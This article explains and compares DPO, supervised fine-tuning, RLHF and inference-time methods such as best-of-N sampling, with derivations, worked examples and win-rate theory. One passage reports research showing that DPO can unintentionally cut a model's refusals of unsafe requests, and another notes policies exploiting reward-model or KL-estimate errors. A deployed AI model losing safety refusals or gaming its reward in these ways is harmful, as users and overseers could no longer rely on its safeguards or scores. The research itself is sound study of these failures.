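# Direct Preference Optimization and supervised fine-tuning compared with inference-time alignment

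## The methods compared and how a win rate is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It first learns from a vast collection of mostly web text, in a long stage called pretraining. This gives it broad knowledge but little tendency to answer questions the way people would like. Developers can improve its answers by training it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. They can also leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model produces an answer, for instance by having it write several and keeping the best. Researchers call this second approach inference-time alignment (also test-time alignment), because inference means running a trained model. The training methods they most often compare it with are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

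### Training on an answer, a pair or a score

Given some text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and, instead of answering, extends the pattern with the same question about Germany and Italy. Researchers use the reinforcement learning term *policy* for a model viewed as assigning probabilities to answers. The policy π gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability π(*y* | *x*), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

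A prompt with no single correct answer shows the training options better. Lambert compares two replies to a user who writes that they are panicking because they have to give a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply is to practice the slides and stop overthinking, while the warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and some rest.

In SFT, a developer picks the warm reply as an example and trains the model to reproduce it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the example answer:

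$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the less likely tokens have most of the influence on training. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens because the aim is to answer users, not to imitate them. SFT trains the model to copy example replies, and its loss has no term for replies to avoid, so the blunt reply does not appear in it.

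A preference pair brings the blunt reply back in. It consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that says which of them a person (or another model) preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. To turn pairs into something a computer can optimize, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

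$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the warm reply scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the formula predicts that 73% of judgments will favor the warm one. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. The formula is a strong assumption about people, since it places all answers to a prompt on a single scale and treats disagreement as noise. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that real preferences need not follow it.

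A reward model is a network trained to produce those scores. Developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many thousands of pairs. They can then use it to score replies that no person has read.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a reply about the presentation, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, established the usual order of SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, it used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement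 learning.

Left to itself, this last stage would chase the reward model's score into odd corners of the language where the score means little. The objective therefore carries a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting point, normally the model produced by SFT. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over answers the policy writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 2 nats means that a typical answer from the policy is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues want this because the reward model is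 accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Their method, DPO, has the same objective but trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Leaving the weights alone

Best-of-N sampling leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged. With N equal to 16, the model generates sixteen replies to the panicking user, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The reward model can be the same one that RLHF would have used.

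Four other families of methods also leave the main model's weights unchanged. Token-by-token guidance adds a second model's score to the log-probability of each candidate next token, for example to make a sympathetic opening more likely than a brusque one. Prompting places instructions or sample answers before the user's request. Rewriting has a model draft a reply, then revise it in response to criticism. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it writes, along a direction that researchers have already identified for the behavior they want.

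Researchers do not agree on how to classify inference-time methods. *PromptCD* (2026) lists prompting, changes to activations and changes to next-token scores, which leaves no obvious place for methods that pick or revise whole answers. Many methods also fall between categories. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) draw several candidates for each block of tokens and keep the best before moving to the next, with most of the candidates drawn at the start of the answer. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) applies guidance at only 20% to 80% of tokens, those where the model is most uncertain. Some methods also combine inference-time steps with training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revises its first answer using written feedback, a scoring function selects the best of several revisions, and the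 researchers then fine-tune a model on the selected revisions.

Sampling can only return replies that the frozen model can write. If none of the sixteen replies is warm, for example, no reward model can pick a warm one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this limit as the fundamental weakness of sampling methods.

### What still needs training

Inference-time alignment, which papers often present as a way to avoid training, does avoid training the main model, but most of these methods depend on a reward model that has to be trained. For example, *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and trained its guiding reward model on a public set of preference pairs for one epoch (one pass through the data). It used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by updating only a small set of added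 weights. The DPO baseline used the same starting model, data, number of epochs and LoRA method, so the two almost certainly took similar amounts of compute to train. DPO produced a single altered model, while GenARM left the original model unchanged and produced a guide that must run beside it.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, trained even more, first an SFT model and then two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. For their search, Quamar and colleagues downloaded scoring models that others had trained, with between 66 million and 7 billion parameters, instead of training their own.

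So the real contrast concerns which weights change and when the computing takes place.

| Method | What needs training | Main model's weights | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | the main model, on example answers | change | none |
| RLHF | a reward model, then the main model | change | none |
| DPO | the main model, on preference pairs | change | none |
| Best-of-N | a reward model | fixed | N answers to write and score |
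| Token-by-token guidance | a scoring model | fixed | a second model running at every token, or more |
| Prompting | nothing | fixed | a longer prompt |
| Rewriting | often nothing | fixed | one or more further drafts |
| Activation steering | a direction for each behavior | fixed | a small change inside the model |

A developer trains a model once, however many answers it later gives, while the last column shows the computation needed for each answer. Rafailov and colleagues thought best-of-N computationally impractical even for moderate N. But keeping the main model fixed lets a developer redirect it easily by swapping the guide, and a small guide can steer a model too large for its owner to fine-tune.

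### Why DPO and SFT became the baselines

The frozen model in these experiments is often already an SFT model, so comparing the steered model against it measures what the steering adds.

Researchers compare inference-time methods with DPO because it is convenient and makes the comparison fair. DPO learns from the same preference pairs as a reward model, so both sides can use identical data, and it doesn't require reinforcement learning. It also spread quickly among models that anyone can download. Lambert dates this to the months after the 2023 DPO paper, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that DPO worked well with a lower learning rate (smaller training steps). Xu and colleagues could therefore compare GenARM with published DPO versions of Tülu 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters without training the larger ones themselves. In the 2023 paper, DPO was itself the new method, and best-of-N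 was the strong baseline it had to match.

DPO is an easy baseline to run, but it is not necessarily the best training method, so a method that beats it may not beat other kinds of training. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning continues to outperform simpler alternatives, including DPO, though he admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, Safe-RLHF, a version of RLHF with an explicit limit on harm, achieved the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

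### Counting wins

Most of these comparisons report a win rate. Two methods answer the same prompts, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the answer from the method under study. The judge is sometimes a person but far more often a strong language model. A tie usually counts as half a win. For example, Xu and colleagues report that GenARM won 48.00% of its comparisons with DPO, tied 6.89% and lost 45.11%, which gives a win rate of 51.44%. They used 300 prompts, so the standard error is about three points and neither method is clearly better.

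How ties are counted can change a win rate by more than the difference between the methods being compared. Quamar and colleagues define a win rate that counts only strict wins, which would make the same record 48%. Elsewhere in their paper they use a "win-tie" percentage, which would make it 55%. Judges can also be swayed by which answer they read first, so *LRHP* (2024) has GPT-4 judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

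A win rate depends on the opponent. *Preference learning made easy* therefore defines it against a fixed distribution of competing answers. The usual opponents are the reference model, answers written by people, and a strong commercial model such as GPT-4. GenARM was level with DPO but scored 69% against ARGS, an earlier guidance method that applies a reward model for complete answers to half-written ones. The contrast is starker in Quamar and colleagues' preprint, where best-of-N sampling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat that model's ordinary answers on 69% of prompts in a test of harmlessness. Against a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the same technique raised the small model's win rate only from 42.0% to 42.7%.

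The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of one method's win rate against another from their results against a shared opponent. Each win rate *p* corresponds to a score gap, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the sum of the gaps converts back to a percentage. GenARM scored 69% against ARGS, and ARGS scored 27% against DPO, which predicts 46% for GenARM against DPO. The same calculation through Transfer-Q, another guidance method in the study, predicts 53%. The direct measurement, as above, was 51%. Errors of that size would be larger than many of the differences that papers report, so win rates against different opponents are a poor guide to how two methods would fare against each other.

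Changing the judge or its prompt can reverse a result. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO. DPO's win rate was 47% when they asked GPT-4 simply which summary was better, 54% when the prompt also mentioned conciseness, and 58% with human judges. They attributed the 47% to GPT-4's preference for longer, more repetitive summaries than people like, and used the conciseness prompt for their main results.

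## How DPO works, and how it differs from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning because the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which ties each reward function to one policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this link to train the policy directly on preference comparisons.

### From the reward objective to a loss on pairs

For a given prompt, a little algebra turns the RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty, into

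$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big)$$

where

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizing constant Z(x) makes the probabilities in $\pi_r$ sum to one. It doesn't depend on the policy π, so the only way to raise the objective is to shrink the KL divergence on the right, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals $\pi_r$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Researchers often call this a tilted distribution.

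Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 2.79, which is Z. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, and the new policy is 0.32 nats from the reference, so the objective comes to 1.03. A policy that always gave answer C would get a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39, which is worse than the reference model's 0.7. A smaller β gives rewards more weight, so answer C gets a probability of 0.80 at β = 0.5 but only 0.26 at β = 5. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps its probability of zero, whatever its reward.

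The formula is hard to use for real prompts because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. RLHF moves the model toward the tilted distribution by trial and error. Some inference-time methods are designed to sample from roughly the same distribution without changing the weights, since the formula requires only a reference model and a reward.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

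$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For answer C, the logarithm of 0.53/0.2 is 0.97 and the logarithm of Z is 1.03, which add up to its reward of 2. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out. For C and A, the log-ratios 0.97 and −1.03 differ by 2, which is the true reward gap. The formula predicts that 88% of judgments favor C over A.

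So the probability of each human judgment depends only on the best policy and the reference model. Putting the policy in training in place of the best one, and asking it to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

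Training averages this loss over all pairs. It is the same loss used to train the reward model in RLHF, except that β times the log-ratio replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the implicit reward, hence their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The DPO paper also proves that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same judgments and have the same best policy. In each set of reward functions that are equivalent in this way, exactly one has the form of a log-ratio, the one for which Z equals 1. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, which becomes important later.

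### What a training step does

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Later in training, the preferred answer might have a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3, which means the preferred answer is about seven times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one is a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin inside the logistic function is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47.

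The gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change the weights, is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers. The bracket pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight for each pair, and it depends on how badly the implicit reward currently orders the two answers. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 at the margin of 0.5. A pair that the policy orders correctly by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, while one it orders wrongly by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

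β has a double role here. It is the strength of the KL penalty in the original objective, and in the loss it converts log-ratios into reward. With a small β, the policy has to move a long way from the reference before the loss treats a pair as settled.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 also differ by 5, so they give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss of 0.47. But the preferred answer is now less than a fiftieth as likely as before training. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability this pair lost has gone to other answers, which the data contain no judgment about.

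Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss falls. Several groups had already observed it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data too, so it isn't limited to the training pairs.

This is often harmless. A drop of 4 nats over 200 tokens lowers each token's probability by about 2% on average, and the lost probability may go to other wordings of the same reply. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

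The simplest way to test where DPO moves probability is to train on a single prompt with one-token answers. In one such experiment, the prompt contained a statement and the model had to reply whether it agreed. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The probability moved to lower-case variants of the same word, which is harmless. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, but there the probability moved to forms of "Yes", the opposite answer. Earlier papers had attributed this displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples, but a single prompt with one-token answers is enough to produce it.

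They explain this geometrically. A language model scores each token by how well the token's stored vector matches the model's internal state. A DPO step moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the negative meaning they share. The difference can point toward an unrelated word or one with the opposite meaning.

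For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They summed the states along each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred answers became more likely in the low-scoring groups and less likely in the high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits separating the two texts, a measure proposed in an earlier paper, did not predict the effect.

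The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the preference labels favor only refusal. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two replies to each of a set of unsafe requests, labeled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

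Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Both remedies take few extra resources. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO works well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is mostly harmless there. The risk is greatest when the two answers in a pair are similar, and common datasets contain many such pairs. According to *DPO-Shift*, the builders of the widely used UltraFeedback dataset had different language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 choose among the answers.

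Best-of-N sampling cannot fail in this way because the language model is frozen, so its probabilities do not change. Errors come from how the reward model selects among answers the language model would have generated anyway.

### One good answer, a fixed pair or a fresh reply

The training signals of SFT and DPO differ more than one would expect from their formulas. For the user panicking about a presentation, SFT trains only on the warm reply. Its gradient is the first term in the brackets of DPO's gradient, with the same weight for every example, so each step directly raises the probability of the warm reply. Unlike DPO, SFT won't lower that probability to widen the margin over the blunt reply, but it keeps raising it even after the model strongly prefers the warm reply.

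DPO trains on both the preferred and the rejected reply and learns from the difference between them. In the original method, the reference model writes both replies and people label them, so the pairs show the model's typical mistakes. But developers usually reuse a public dataset of replies from other models. If the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred replies and using the result as the reference. This makes the data more typical of what the model being trained would write, and it means SFT is normally a stage of DPO training as well as an alternative to it.

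In RLHF, the model writes a new reply at every training step and the reward model scores it. Suppose training has led the model to answer every anxious user with a list of ten breathing exercises. The reward model can give that reply a low score as soon as it appears, whereas a dataset collected months earlier has no example of it. Researchers call training on the current model's replies "online" training and training on a fixed dataset "offline" training.

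Online training requires more computing resources than DPO. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO needs a critic, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect, in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Without such an estimate, the updates vary greatly from one sample to the next. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no text during training.

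Fresh replies from the model add little to training unless something judges their quality. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a version of SPIN, a method that treats a human demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own reply as the rejected one. This version's average update is identical to that of SFT. Lowering the probability of replies sampled at random from the model changes nothing on average, because the probabilities of all replies must still sum to one. RLHF therefore differs from SFT and DPO by combining fresh replies with a score of their quality.

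### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

If DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective, they should produce the same model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do under ideal conditions. These conditions are that people's judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a single true reward, the reward model can represent that reward, the policy network can represent the corresponding tilted distribution, comparisons are unlimited, and training finds the true minimum of each loss.

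Swamy and colleagues prove a related result that holds for datasets of any size. If the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, and the policy that best fits the data is among those the network can represent, DPO and RLHF have the same solution. A shortage of data then hurts both equally, and reinforcement learning has no advantage in theory. Intuitively, this is because a reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons themselves, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments.

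In practice each of the conditions can fail, with different consequences.

DPO fits one reward for everybody, but the combined preferences of groups with different tastes don't generally follow any single Bradley-Terry formula. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO then ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. That chance is a kind of win rate, although minimizing the DPO loss doesn't generally maximize a model's win rate.

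In one example, half the annotators give three answers the rewards 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the first two answers are equally common in the dataset and the third makes up 2% of it, DPO ranks the second answer highest. If the third makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first answer highest, even with the same annotators and unlimited data. A reward model fitted to these comparisons has the same flaw, so this is no reason to prefer RLHF, and a best-of-N sampler using that reward model would have it too.

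The DPO loss includes the reference model, but it uses only the answers in the preference pairs, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved on other answers, as displacement shows. RLHF estimates the KL penalty on text that the policy itself writes, so it can detect the policy drifting toward text the reference model would rarely produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, while online reinforcement learning needs only a weaker, partial condition. Global coverage means that no policy under consideration can make any answer more likely than its probability in the data multiplied by some fixed factor. If there are only three possible answers, sampled equally often, the factor is 3. But there are so many possible paragraph-length answers that no dataset comes close to global coverage.

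Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap between DPO and online methods but doubt that coverage fully explains the gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, performs well on several benchmarks.

**Limited networks.** Even perfect coverage is not enough if the policy network cannot represent the right distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely, so training should lower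 θ.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. With β = 2 and only these comparisons, θ ends at 0.5. The best answer's probability drops from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. DPO has made the model worse, even with unlimited, noise-free data and an exact minimum of the loss. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ, and so would DPO if most comparisons had been between the first and second answers.

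Gopalan and colleagues show that, in general, DPO finds the nearest reward function that the policy can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number during training. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so that it no longer distorts the weights. The example has only one adjustable number, while a real network has billions, and the proof assumes a β large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. The example shows that DPO can make a policy worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

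A restriction on the reward model has the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues work out all four combinations, assuming unlimited data.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best distribution** | DPO and RLHF are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

They confirmed the pattern with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF outperformed DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they left the whole policy trainable and weakened the reward model.

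It's unclear where large models belong in this table. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder than the reward model's. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token according to how well the answer is likely to turn out from there, which depends on both the reward and how the reference model tends to continue. For example, opening with "I'm sorry you're so stressed" is a good choice only if a helpful reply usually follows. This suggests that a policy will often reach its limits before a reward model of the same size. But reward models are frequently smaller than the policies they are used to train. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

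**Finite data.** The same difference in difficulty affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which only k out of d features influence the reward. From n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reach an error of around k log(d)/n. DPO's implicit reward mixes the true reward with the reference model's probabilities, so it no longer depends on only k features, and no estimator can beat an error of around d/n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log(d) is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as much data, leaving constants aside. Reaching the better rate requires a computationally intensive search over combinations of features, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee.

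This doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that both methods search the same set of reward functions. Here the reward model is limited to simple ones. When Shi and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 real comparisons, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage was larger with less data.

### Online and iterated DPO

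Many of these objections apply to DPO on a fixed dataset, so an obvious response is to collect new preference pairs during training. In online DPO, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or a stronger language model ranks them, and the policy trains on the new pairs with the usual DPO loss. Iterated DPO repeats this in rounds. Liu and colleagues treat offline versus online learning as one of the main divisions among DPO variants.

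Swamy and colleagues tested whether online DPO improves on offline DPO, using Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same SFT model on the same comparisons. For online DPO, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. They kept the loss, hyperparameters and number of training steps the same as for offline DPO. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, with GPT-4o as judge. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any additional human judgments.

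This result contradicts the information argument, so Swamy and colleagues looked for its cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped further if the extra samples simply made optimization easier. The gain also persisted when the SFT model had written every answer in the dataset, so it did not depend on training the reward model on varied data.

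Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging is easier to learn than writing. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training then only has to consider policies that do well by a simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. Two findings support this. A separate reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one forced to add up scores token by token, and DPO's implicit reward did worse than both. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also almost as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy. They claim only that this explanation has the least evidence against it, and their experiments cover one task, summarization, where the output is quick to judge but takes some skill to write.

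Online DPO also has limits that better sampling doesn't remove. Shi and colleagues studied a sampling scheme that sometimes draws both answers from the current policy, and sometimes draws one from a version pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back toward it. With a capable enough policy, this makes the DPO loss closely approximate the true objective. It can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way. But the approximation gets worse as the range of rewards widens, and in their experiments RLHF had a clear advantage at the largest reward scale. When the reward model is accurate but the policy network can't represent the best distribution, online DPO in some cases reaches the same solution as offline DPO, which is worse than RLHF's.

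Fresh pairs don't prevent displacement either. It occurred in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment even though the models had written both replies in every pair. Repeated rounds could make displacement worse, because an improved model tends to write good answers that resemble one another. Choosing the best and worst of 25 answers, as Swamy and colleagues did, should produce a sharper contrast than comparing two random ones.

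Online DPO also loses much of DPO's appeal, because it needs a reward model or some other judge and the policy has to generate text throughout training. The 25-sample version generates 25 answers to each training prompt and keeps the best and the worst. Best-of-25 sampling similarly picks the best of 25 answers, but it has to do so for every user request, whereas online DPO does this computation once, during training, and the result goes into the weights.

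## Theory of best-of-N sampling and trained models

Best-of-N sampling is simple enough for researchers to calculate much of its behavior exactly. If the reward model is perfect, best-of-N comes very close to the highest win rate any method can reach at the same distance from the reference model. If the reward model makes mistakes, drawing more samples can eventually make the answers worse, and theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is still the right way to choose an answer in that case.

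### Win rate and KL divergence

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that RLHF and best-of-N change the reference model in the same way. Both multiply each answer's reference probability by a weight that rises with its reward. In the tilted distribution that RLHF and DPO aim for, the weight is proportional to exp(r/β). In best-of-N it depends only on the answer's rank. If u is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y, then

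$$\pi_N(y\mid x)=N\,u^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With N = 16, best-of-N sampling makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 14 times as likely and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

The win rate against the reference model follows from a counting argument. Draw N candidates, then one more answer for the opponent. All N + 1 answers come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent wins only if its answer is the highest, which happens with probability 1/(N+1), so best-of-N wins N/(N+1) of the time. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the weight. For the winning answer, ln u averages −1/N, so

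$$\text{KL}=\ln N+(N-1)\left(-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Neither number depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward function.

Gui and colleagues then looked for the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. This is the RLHF problem with the rank u in place of the reward, so the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a weight proportional to exp(cu), where the constant c depends on the KL divergence allowed. The last column below uses their formula for this policy.

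| N | Win rate | KL (nats) | Best possible win rate at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 99.2% |

The gap is largest at N = 2, where it is under one percentage point. Ordinary RLHF uses the raw reward in the exponent instead of the rank, so it is generally not optimal by this measure. If a few answers score far above the rest, RLHF uses much of its KL divergence to make those answers more likely, even though a win by a wide margin counts the same as a narrow one.

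Going from 16 samples to 128 raises the win rate against a single sample by only five points because both rates are close to 100%. By the same counting argument, best-of-128 beats best-of-16 directly in 128 of 144 comparisons, or 89%.

This optimality is useful only to the extent that KL divergence measures unwanted change. Gui and colleagues found that it can do this poorly, since the length of answers varied widely in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect. They see this as another advantage of best-of-N, which does not need to estimate the KL. RLHF has to estimate it from a limited number of samples while optimizing against that estimate, so it can exploit errors in the estimate.

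The table compares best-of-N with the best distribution that training could produce, not with what a training run achieves. A model that learned the best-of-N distribution would need only one sample per answer. SFT on the best of N samples has exactly this distribution as its optimum, but Gui and colleagues found that it learns inefficiently. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst of the N samples. Under the best-of-N distribution, the log-ratios of the best and worst samples differ on average by (N−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)), which is about 18 for N = 8. This formula sets how far apart training should push the two answers, whereas in DPO that gap depends on β.

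### When the formulas hold

The formulas assume continuous rewards, so that no two samples tie. They also assume that the judge deciding wins uses the same scores as the reward model selecting answers.

The first assumption fails when the model has few plausible answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, best-of-N can return the better answer every time, which puts it ln 2 = 0.69 nats from the reference. The divergence formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. The win rate in this example never exceeds 75%, counting ties as half. Beirami and colleagues prove that both the divergence and win-rate formulas are upper bounds in general.

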